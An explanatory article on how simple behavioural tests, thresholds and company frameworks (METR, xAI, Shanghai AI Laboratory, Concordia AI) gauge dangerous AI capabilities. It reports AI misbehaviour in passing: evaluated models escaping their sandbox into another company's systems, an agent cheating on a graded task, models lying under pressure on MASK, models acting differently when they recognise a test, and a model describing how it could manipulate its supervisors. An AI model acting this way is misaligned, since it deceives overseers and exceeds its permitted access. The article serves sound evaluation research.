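# Simple behavioural tests as indicators of dangerous capabilities in advanced AI systems

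## What is a simple behavioural test of a dangerous capability?

A simple behavioural test is a cheap, quickly repeated check in which a tester gives an AI system a question, a short task or a series of prompts and scores only what it outputs or does. AI companies, outside evaluators and government institutes run such tests on general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which handle many kinds of work. They want to know whether a new system could help someone build a weapon, attack computer networks or act beyond human control. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

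A dangerous capability is an ability that would make it materially easier for a person, a group or the AI system itself to cause severe harm. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gave a more exact definition in August 2026, in the second part of CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Musheno considers a skill dangerous when it loosens a constraint that has so far hindered some plausible harm, and significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. Unlike writing good sonnets, finding flaws in software qualifies as dangerous, even though defenders can use the same skill to find and repair those flaws first.

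### Three questions that tests often mix

Much of the field's vocabulary dates from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023). The paper divides the evaluation of general-purpose models into dangerous-capability evaluations, which cover what a model can do, and alignment evaluations, which cover whether it tends to apply those abilities harmfully. It defines "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, long-horizon planning and "self-proliferation", which includes breaking out of a local environment and earning the money to rent more computing power.

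In 2023 this was largely a plan for future work, and very few existing evaluations addressed harm on that scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes capability evaluations as almost ubiquitous but very uneven in rigour. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses the two-way split to argue that a system's completing a task is weak evidence about when it would attempt that task unprompted.

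A third question is whether the model resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous abilities. Shevlane and colleagues treated this as part of alignment, but later writers gave it its own category. In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which distinguishes "maximal capability" evaluations, run before the developer adds safeguards, from "safeguard" evaluations, run afterwards.

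A refusal can have three causes that a tester needs to separate. Suppose a tester asks a public chatbot a hazardous chemistry question and it replies, "I can't help with that". The model may not know the answer, it may know the answer but tend to decline because of its training, or it may have written an answer that a separate filter blocked. A tester who records only "no harmful output" cannot tell which of these happened. The difference matters if somebody later finds a way round the filter or trains the refusals away, because a model that knows the answer might then give it.

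The categories overlap. Refusal is a tendency of the model, but developers also rely on it as a safeguard. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) treat refusal as a propensity. They note a similar overlap with truthfulness, since a model that gives more true answers than its predecessor may have become more honest or may simply know more. In practice, testers separate the categories by setting up the tests differently. To measure capability, they remove obstacles, for instance by using a "helpful-only" version of the model that has no refusal training. To measure propensity, they let the model choose between courses of action and watch what it does by default. To measure safeguards, they put every protection in place and try hard to get past them.

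Propensity is the hardest of these to establish because it includes how a model would behave in situations nobody has tried. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that says it does not object to being shut down. That answer is little evidence of what the model would do if it had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown.

### What makes a test behavioural, and what makes it simple

A test is behavioural when its score depends only on the model's outputs and actions, such as the multiple-choice answer it picks, the program it writes or the commands it runs. Grey and Segerie list "black-box" and "input-output" evaluation as other names for this. The alternative is to examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the activity they produce as it runs. A tester may first train the model further on relevant examples, which changes its weights, but the test is still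 behavioural if the score depends only on what the model then outputs or does.

Nearly all current evaluations are behavioural. This makes sense for capabilities, since the concern is what the system can do, whatever goes on inside it. Behavioural tests are also practical, because outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes these limits and sets out three access levels. At the lowest, an evaluator has black-box access and minimal information, and can do little except send inputs and read the replies. But outputs alone do not explain why the model produced them, and in 2023 Shevlane and colleagues urged evaluators to look at internal mechanisms as well.

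Simplicity is a matter of degree. The simplest tests cost little, finish quickly, need no trained human participants and can be marked by computer. Anyone can repeat them in the same form, so their results can be compared. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated and infers their relative risk. For example, the developer might check whether the new model scores consistently lower on sets of biology questions. The inference can be no more reliable than the earlier evaluation.

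Making tests more realistic quickly increases the work they require. Grey and Segerie report that for one set of seven AI-research tasks, the human comparison group alone worked for more than 568 hours, excluding the time spent designing and trying out the tasks. Red-teaming, in which people act as an adversary and search for weaknesses, is hard to classify as simple or complex. Typing a prompt takes almost no effort, but red teams often consist of human experts who adapt each attempt to the last reply, so another team may not be able to repeat the exercise exactly.

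### From quiz questions to human trials

Knowledge questions are the easiest kind of test to run. MMLU, a widely used set, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, many from real academic and professional examinations. A harmless example would be "Which part of a cell releases most of its energy?", with four options. Marking is instant, but the raw score overstates knowledge because some guesses are correct. A system that knows the answer to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest will score about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to real knowledge of only 20%. Some sets, such as GPQA, use questions that a simple web search cannot answer. These questions are harder, and they are also more relevant to danger, because a model that only repeats what a search engine returns adds little to what an attacker already has.

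Troubleshooting questions are a step closer to practice. They describe a procedure that has gone wrong and ask for the cause or the remedy. A harmless example might describe a loaf that rose and then collapsed, give the recipe, proving time and oven temperature, and ask what to change. Textbooks often contain little of this knowledge, which people usually learn by failing, and a novice without it can get stuck even with a good recipe. The answers are still easy to score, because the tester can offer a choice of diagnoses or mark short answers against a key. But someone with practical experience has to write the questions, and the model only has to name the remedy, not carry it out.

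Some tests require the system to act, using tools to complete a short task. The tester places it in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), gives it tools such as a command line, and sets a goal. Grey and Segerie give the example of writing a program to find duplicate files in a directory. The software around the model, known as scaffolding, prompts it for several candidate programs, selects the most promising, runs it and feeds back the result. If the program crashes on an empty directory, the scaffolding prompts the model for a fix, and the loop continues. Cybersecurity evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the system must find a piece of hidden information and a computer can check the answer. Testers can roughly gauge a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, from seconds to hours. Automatic marking can mislead, however. Grey and Segerie note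 a run in which an AI agent cheated instead of solving the problem, which left open whether it had the ability being tested.

Human uplift trials are the most realistic of these tests, but they are not simple. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare their performance. A harmless trial might ask volunteers to repair the same faulty program, half of them with an AI assistant and half with web search alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways such a trial can go wrong even when the random assignment is sound: members of the comparison group use AI anyway, participants share what they have learned, or the developer updates the model halfway through. It also recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which is stricter than most fields use. No one can run such a trial every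 week on every version of a model, and this is much of the reason researchers want simpler tests that could substitute for it.

### Proxies, thresholds, elicitation and uplift

A proxy task is a safe task that testers use in place of a dangerous one because they think both need the same skills. Testers cannot try a model out on a live pathogen or a real power grid. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems, CSIS said that safe tests should not try to reproduce real settings perfectly. Testers who use a proxy are therefore claiming that it resembles the dangerous task, and they need separate evidence for that claim. They are also constantly tempted to choose the proxy that is easiest to mark.

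A threshold is a level of ability that is meant to trigger further testing or stronger protection. It may be set as a score, such as 80% on a question set, or as a description, such as "could give a beginner substantial help". Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that thresholds can serve as early warnings or as red lines. Companies have set theirs at quite different levels.

Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It can change a score substantially. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to use at least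 state-of-the-art elicitation and to match it to the abilities of likely misusers. The worst behaviour that testers find sets only a lower bound on what is possible, so when Grey and Segerie describe dangerous-capability evaluations as giving "upper bounds" on risk, that is better read as the aim of elicitation than as its usual result.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. If 20 in 100 people succeed without AI and 30 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The same result can be reported as success becoming 1.5 times as common, or as the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rising by a factor of about 1.7, so readers need to know which measure a headline figure uses. Organisations also define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials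 in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND count any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI institute means gains by bad actors on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the term for improvement from one model version to the next.

Every definition of uplift requires a baseline, but testers often leave it out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team reports for rarely measuring what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. The choice of baseline also matters, because if each new model is compared only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

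### Ladders and gates

CSIS uses the image of a gate and a ladder to connect these terms to actual danger. The gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to reach the gate: expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Almost all actors already have some of these resources. AI can add missing rungs by supplying information, writing code, drawing up plans or troubleshooting failures, and the important measure is the distance that remains after this help.

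A model that explains uranium enrichment accurately would get the same mark on a knowledge test whoever used it, but how much it helped someone build a weapon would depend on the user. A novice may learn a great deal from it but would still lack centrifuges, fissile material and a place to work undisturbed. A trained nuclear engineer probably knew most of the explanation already, so would learn less, and would still lack the material. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has the staff and many of the facilities. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower the remaining barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for such states.

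The gap between passing a test and being able to cause harm also varies by field. Most steps in a cyberattack depend on code and network access, so a capable model can help with many of them or carry out much of the attack itself. Biological and nuclear weapons require physical materials and facilities, which a model's answers can't provide. A high score on a realistic hacking task is therefore stronger evidence that a model could cause harm than an equally high score on a biology quiz.

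The picture shows what else an evaluator has to find out, though not how many rungs a given score corresponds to. CSIS wants evaluations to specify the harmful outcome; the actor and what that actor already has; the bottleneck that the model weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale or required skill; the remaining physical constraints; and any benefit to defenders. A question set can help with the bottleneck by showing whether the model has the missing knowledge. Most of the other items depend on facts about people, equipment and institutions, which an evaluator has to gather elsewhere.

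## Who has proposed relying on simple tests, and how would they work?

A test score leaves out most of what an evaluator needs to know about danger, but an organisation can still decide in advance how it will respond when a model reaches a certain score. Several have published plans for doing so. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that evaluates AI systems, drafted a policy that uses simple tests only to determine whether a developer must run more demanding ones. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, went further and proposed making release conditional on test scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, sort models into risk zones, each with its own release rules.

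### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks policy for companies whose models are well behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models. It shows how a company could rely on simple tests. In *Published company policies*, METR describes its own drafts as illustrative and not as recommendations, so the template does not commit METR to the view that companies should rely on such tests.

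The developer may treat its model as safe to build and release, as far as catastrophes are concerned, while three conditions hold. The model must score below a General Capability Threshold, a set of limits on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. It must also score below the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, which are limits on easy-to-run tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. Finally, the developer must not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data. If any condition fails, the developer moves to METR's Frontier Measures, which begin with a much fuller evaluation.

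The model has to stay below the limit on every listed test, so a low score in biology cannot offset a high score in hacking. Each test a company adds makes the policy stricter, but also makes a false alarm more likely, because one lucky result is enough to trigger one. METR accepts this and wants the limits set cautiously. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary evaluation, while a missed alarm could mean that nobody seriously examines a hazardous model.

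METR left the limits blank, but beside each one it listed scores that human experts or well-known models had achieved. It wants the Pre-Hazard limits to be significantly below these scores. For biology it suggests ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test on how to fix a laboratory protocol that the test's makers have altered. Human experts score 79%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1% and its older GPT-4o 57.4%, both using the most common of 32 answers to each question. On BioLP-bench, where the model must find the one mistake that would make a protocol fail, the average expert scores 38.4%, o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. To stay well below all of these scores, a company would need a ProtocolQA limit of perhaps 50% and a BioLP-bench limit under 20%.

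The hacking example is eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in real software. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score of the listed models, at only 14.1%. This is an F1 score, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of reported flaws that are real and *R* is the share of real flaws that the model finds. A model that found a fifth of the flaws, with nine false reports for every true one, would score about 13%. Reading that score as "gets 13% of questions right" would misjudge how useful the model was to an attacker with time to check its reports.

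For general ability, METR gives early 2024 as an example of where to fix the frontier, but limits tied to a date quickly become outdated. METR's reference score on the programming test HumanEval is 91.0%, achieved by GPT-4o. By July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported 94.5% for Qwen-3-8b, a model small enough to run on a good home computer. If the limit were set below GPT-4o's score, Qwen-3-8b would need the full evaluation. A company could raise the limit as the field advances, but "behind the frontier" would then mean only that other models are more capable, and a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

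The template does ask developers to make some effort to get good scores from the model. METR mentions step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts. For tests in which the model uses tools, it wants developers to try several kinds of scaffolding and check the transcripts for trivial failures. Developers would also use their smaller models to estimate how much computing power it would take to cross each limit, and share the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months. METR acknowledges that "simple benchmarks are only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and uses the wide safety margins to compensate.

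The simple tests only determine when a second stage starts, and all the difficult judgments are made in that stage. Once a model crosses a limit, the developer looks for tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could do, and checks whether the model still fails them after serious efforts to improve its performance, including further training and better tools. The developer may also run a human uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps non-experts with safe laboratory tasks. A committee and an outside organisation then decide which abilities the developer has ruled out. If they cannot rule one out, the developer adds the matching safeguards or stops development. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one evaluated.

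### xAI's framework from draft to June 2026

In February 2025, xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* for future versions of Grok. The draft listed six tests for misuse, each with an example limit and a score for comparison. xAI said it would choose the final tests and limits later.

| Test | What the model has to do | Example limit | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answer practical laboratory questions, some with images | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best models of January 2025 |
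| WMDP-Bio | Answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repair an altered laboratory protocol | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake in an altered protocol | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
| Cybench | Solve professional-level capture-the-flag challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model of 2024, with ten attempts |
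| WMDP-Cyber | Answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous hacking knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

These limits are very low. GPT-4, released in 2023, had already exceeded both WMDP limits. The WMDP questions have four options, so after correcting for guessing, a score of 65% on WMDP-Bio means knowing about 53% of the answers, and GPT-4's 82.2% means knowing about 76%. The limit on the virology test was less than half of the best models' scores at the time. A company that wanted to compete with those models could hardly have planned to build one that knew so much less.

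The limits make sense if they apply to the model after xAI has added its safeguards. xAI wrote that safeguards count as adequate only if Grok's scores stay within the limits, and it named refusal training and filters among the safeguards it might use. METR's limits concern the model's underlying ability. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of the questions on WMDP-Bio, and its developer trains it to refuse half of them. A refusal scores nothing, so the model now gets about 40%. That score is well within the limit in xAI's draft, but METR's template would still require the developer to start a full evaluation, because the model's ability remains at 80%.

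A low score under the draft could therefore reflect either ignorance or refusal. Using refusals to lower the score also hinders honest users, since the virology test consists of practical questions that a working virologist might ask. To address this, xAI planned to let some vetted users past the refusals, so the same model could be within the limit for the public and far above it for a trusted laboratory. The o1-preview and o1 scores in METR's reference list also come from versions with safeguards already in place, so they may understate what those models knew.

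For loss of control, the draft relied mainly on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. The tester asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then asks it again in a setting that gives the model a reason to lie. If the second answer differs from the first, it counts as a lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. xAI suggested requiring a lying rate below 50%. It also proposed limits on how strongly a model's stated preferences favoured power or the spread of similar AIs, and a minimum score for "corrigibility", here meaning that the model does not try to protect its values from change. All of these measure propensity, unlike the biology and hacking tests.

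The framework that xAI (2025) adopted on 20 August still named five of the six misuse tests, dropping only ProtocolQA, but removed their numerical limits. Its only remaining numerical limits were on two other tests. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private biology and chemistry set that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to stay below 1 in 2. The first limit is explicitly a test of safeguards, which the draft had left unclear. After the change, xAI had no published score at which ability alone would count as dangerous. For hacking, the company cited outside assessments that rated its models below a human professional, and for nuclear weapons it cited the strict controls on nuclear material.

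On 30 December xAI (2025) reissued the document as its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with California's new frontier AI transparency law. xAI kept both limits and added that its pre-release reviews include benchmark results such as WMDP scores, but it did not say which scores would count against a release. It also promised to look at catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company.

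The version in force since 30 June 2026 contains no numerical limits and names no tests. xAI (2026) still divides model behaviour into three groups: openness to abuse, worrying propensities and "dual-use" capabilities, which serve both good and harmful ends. It still requires evaluation before public release and uses both public and internal benchmarks. The new text refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without giving their values, and xAI makes the final decision by judging all the evidence together, including how reliable the tests were. Its methods now include human uplift trials and expert red-teaming. xAI also changed its assessment of hacking and now writes that frontier models with the right software around them can already give attackers meaningful help.

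The 2026 version is in some ways a better policy. A company that weighs several kinds of evidence is less likely to be misled by one bad test, and few evaluators would defend MASK as the main measure of loss of control. But readers can no longer check whether xAI has kept its own rule by comparing a published score with a published limit, as they could with the 2025 versions.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism and xAI's answer

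Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, did make that comparison for the August version. The week after publishing it, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. Its model card, the document that reports a model's test results, listed a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the limit of 50%. Stein-Perlman cited this result and dismissed the whole framework as unserious.

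xAI did not directly acknowledge a breach, according to Stein-Perlman. The model card did defend the release. Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4, xAI wrote, so the overall risk was low, and since the company expected people to use it for programming and not as a general assistant, the MASK result was not a serious concern. Stein-Perlman answered that the rule made no exception for weaker models or particular uses. That is true of the sentence that sets the limit. Elsewhere in the same framework, though, xAI had reserved the right to release a model whose benefits outweigh the risk that a particular benchmark identifies. The company could have appealed to that clause, but it argued that the risk was small, which amounts to saying that MASK was the wrong test for this model. If so, it was a strange choice as the only numerical limit for loss of control.

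Stein-Perlman thinks MASK was the wrong test for any model. It measures whether a model will lie when a user or the operator's instructions push it towards a particular conclusion. The main worry about misalignment is a model that pursues its own goals and behaves well in tests so that people will trust it, and such a model could do very well on MASK. A model could also be honest and still have harmful aims. Stein-Perlman also thinks the 50% limit on lying is far too high even for a test of honesty, partly because a model can avoid lying by evading or refusing the question. Grok 2, for example, lied on 63% of the items and was honest on only 14%. And once a company trains its models to do well on MASK, a good score is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

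Most of this criticism seems right, and it applies well beyond xAI. Stein-Perlman concludes that no behavioural benchmark that a developer runs before release can give strong evidence against catastrophic misalignment. He prefers measures that would limit the damage from a misaligned model, and audits that search for hidden goals. xAI conceded part of the criticism in its framework, noting that a model may change its behaviour if it can recognise a test.

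Stein-Perlman was less dismissive on misuse. He thought the rule of 1 in 20 was on the right track but insufficient, because testing a model on a fixed list of questions reveals little about what a determined user could get from it. If one technique reliably defeats a model's refusals, its average refusal rate is irrelevant, so he wanted red teams to attack the safeguards and the company to watch for new attacks and respond quickly. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, even under attempts to get round its refusals. Yet Stein-Perlman found that a week after the new framework came out, the model still complied with a direct request for instructions for making a chemical weapon, though it later stopped doing so. He guessed that the questions behind the reported rate were unrealistic, perhaps because they stated harmful intentions openly.

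Stein-Perlman had also given the February draft some credit. After another reader challenged his first verdict, he conceded that he had been sloppy about the limits and that those on misuse looked reasonably low compared with the reference scores. He also recognised that xAI meant to bring performance down to these levels, whereas other companies' documents set levels at which to add safeguards. He still had doubts about how xAI would measure performance, because the low limits would mean nothing if the company just tested a model trained to refuse and counted its refusals as success. By August those limits were gone, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were well above those in the draft. xAI did not say what level would worry it.

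### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have a joint framework that bases its thresholds on possible harms rather than test scores. Its red lines mark intolerable outcomes, and its yellow lines are early warnings that a model could contribute to one. Evaluators decide where a line falls by considering the setting where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone the developer needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, and in the red zone it has to suspend development or release.

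In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the scheme to 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The hacking tests included capture-the-flag challenges and a task that required the model to go from analysing a weakness to producing a working attack. No model crossed the yellow line for hacking. In one biology test, the model had to diagnose errors in a laboratory protocol. The laboratory reasoned that this kind of help could lower the technical barrier for an attacker. Other questions tested hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and whether the model refused when it should. In this area, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need detailed threat modelling to reach a firmer conclusion.

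The two results differ because the yellow lines describe scenarios. A model that fails most of the hard capture-the-flag challenges probably cannot carry out a hacking scenario alone, but a model's correct diagnosis of a protocol does not show who would follow the protocol or what equipment they would have. A laboratory that acknowledges this ends up with a "cannot rule out" category, which under METR's template would be a reason to add safeguards or stop.

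No model crossed a red line in any area, and none crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for self-replication and strategic deception, although several reasoning models were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and expanded one set of hacking tests to 32 environments. On capture-the-flag challenges, models quickly solved tasks of low and medium difficulty but consistently failed those that required long planning. Liu and colleagues stopped testing at the end of January 2026, so the results exclude models released later that year.

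Concordia AI also tests models repeatedly and combines the results into risk indices, because a one-off evaluation can't show whether risk is rising or falling. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, based on Concordia AI's report for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the highest index on record had risen over a year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout, although these were among the most capable models available. The index must therefore reflect safeguards or behaviour as well as ability, and a rise could come from a change in any of these. According to the August 2026 update in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the indices had since risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

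Models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter, are a hard case for limits like those in xAI's draft. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adapts the yellow and red lines to these models. Further training can remove a model's refusals, so a score that depends on refusals is of very little use after release. Under the framework, developers should therefore judge the model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do, and treat it as crossing a line at a lower level of released ability than they would for a model they host themselves. Ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on the worst case, but developers can get closer to an upper bound by attempting the harmful modifications themselves before release.

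However, Tse and colleagues consider "simplified evaluation" enough for models well below the frontier. METR's idea is similar and has the same reason behind it, that such a model adds little to what people can already get elsewhere. Whether that is true depends on the rest of the market as well as the model, so the reasoning can fail if the better alternatives are closed and well guarded.

### The case for simple tests, and Ngo's criteria

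The most obvious argument for simple tests is that they are quick and cheap. A small company can run a few hundred multiple-choice questions on every new version of a model in an afternoon. A full evaluation can take a small team about a month and a few million dollars, even when its designers have tried to keep it affordable. If a simple test can reliably identify models that are nowhere near dangerous, evaluators can reserve full evaluations for the rest.

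Public tests also let outsiders check a company's claims. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same questions, and METR's template would require developers to publish their scores with each release. Stein-Perlman could catch the MASK breach without inside information because xAI had published both numbers. He had much less information to check xAI's claim that Grok 4 was below a human professional at hacking. That claim was based on outside testing, and he noticed that xAI had quietly removed the name of the tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, from the model card while keeping the claim. But developers can also train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

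Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, set out four criteria for judging ideas for safety evaluations, and complained that many proposals he saw met none of them. One criterion is that testers can measure the property in question rigorously. Ngo counts simplicity as part of rigour, because every arbitrary choice in a test's design gives the designer another chance to get the result they wanted, and outsiders cannot tell whether the designer did so. This is a better argument for simple tests than their low cost. It counts against more elaborate measures, such as a model's predicted effect on the economy, which depends on far more than the model. It also counts against letting a company set its own limits, as METR's template does, unless the company fixes them before it sees the scores.

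Ngo also wants evaluations to cover abilities that plainly worry people, such as hacking and deception. He thought that tests of automated AI research would alarm only those who already feared an AI catastrophe. One reader disagreed, saying that many people dismiss such fears as science fiction but would stop once they saw AI doing AI research. The reader makes a good point about what would persuade the public, but a company may need to know whether its model can do AI research whatever the public thinks.

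A test should also lead to a useful response. Ngo suspected that people often build evaluations because they are easy to start on, without knowing what anyone should do about the results. He expected demonstrations and new model releases to prompt action more often than test scores do. METR's template meets this standard well because crossing a limit starts a specified process with a named person responsible for it. xAI's August framework made release conditional on a model's MASK result, but the release of Grok Code Fast 1 showed that this condition did little to constrain the company.

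The remaining criterion is that an evaluation should be informative across a wide range of ability, which is why Ngo objects to single pass marks. A pass-or-fail test is informative only around the time when models begin to pass it, because before that every model fails and afterwards every model passes. One early attempt at a test for deception had this problem. Its designer asked a language model how an AI under human supervision might achieve its own goals, then pressed it for examples of how it could manipulate people. The model gave sensible enough answers, such as convincing the humans that its goals matched theirs. The designer concluded that models had mostly passed the test already, so there was no future pass to watch for. The designer also called the test a "not-very-good idea" and did not think it revealed much about whether a model was actually trying to deceive anyone.

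A pass mark alone doesn't warn a developer that a model is approaching a limit. Recording the score as well as the verdict avoids this problem, as does using a scale that runs far above and below current models. Ngo would like to see improvements by orders of magnitude and extrapolate from them. METR's template keeps its pass marks but also requires forecasts of how much more computing power would take a model over each limit, which give developers some warning.

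## What does a pass or a fail establish?

A model that completes a task can do that task, at least in the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have elicited its best performance. A developer that follows METR's template investigates high-scoring models but not low-scoring ones, so a low score needs far more support from other evidence.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Its best example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, one type of flaw in the test. A project called Naptime then put different software around the same model, which now exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all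 of them when allowed several. The original 5% was correct as a lower bound but would have been far too low as an upper bound.

According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), philosophers have defined a capability as something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". On this definition, a failure is evidence of inability only if the system was trying, and whether a language model tries depends heavily on its prompt, tools and training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim describes only a testing configuration if it leaves out how the tester elicited the result. It cites work by METR on tasks in which models act through tools, where the elicitation method changed results much more than the model version did.

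A pass is also limited evidence of capability. Barnett and Thiergart would expect a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions to answer about 60% of further questions from the same set, but the problems real attackers face do not come from a question set. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a system's performance on a test from its underlying capability. If one system solves 80% of a set of mazes and another solves 50%, the first is probably better, but both could be poor if the mazes were easy. Burden would rather measure the largest maze each system can reliably solve, since that should not depend on the mix of mazes in the test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that scores can also overstate a model's capability because its training tasks may closely resemble the test.

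Even so, one success on a dangerous task can matter a great deal, because an attacker may be able to try many times and keep the attempt that works. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* notes that testers need large samples only to measure average performance. To find the best a system can do, they can watch a few attempts closely and step in when something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA, stops it.

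### The inability argument

An inability argument uses failed tests to show that a system is safe. It claims that the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give its standard form, which has six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users or the system itself could follow to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies.
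3. The system cannot do the proxy tasks, even after further training on them.
4. Further training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has at those tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and the system.

A simple test supports only the third premise. Unless the tester has first trained the model on the task, it supports only a weak version of that premise: that the model failed when asked in an ordinary way. The other premises need other evidence, such as expert knowledge of how attacks work or research on how well training reveals hidden abilities. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the assumptions about training were not well understood.

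The second premise makes the proxy task a prerequisite for the harm. Failing a 50-metre swim shows that someone cannot swim the English Channel, but passing it shows almost nothing, since most people who can swim 50 metres could not cross the Channel. A test meant to rule out a danger should therefore be an easy task that any system capable of the harm could do. Clymer and colleagues suggest using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, as a proxy for surviving and earning money on the internet without help. A model that could not open the account would be unlikely to manage this, but success would be little cause for alarm.

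Their proxy for biological weapons, scoring above 50% on a set of questions about developing them, is less convincing as a prerequisite. A model that scored 45% could still know the one thing a particular attacker was missing. Question sets often have this weakness, because reaching a pass mark on many questions is not a necessary step in an attack.

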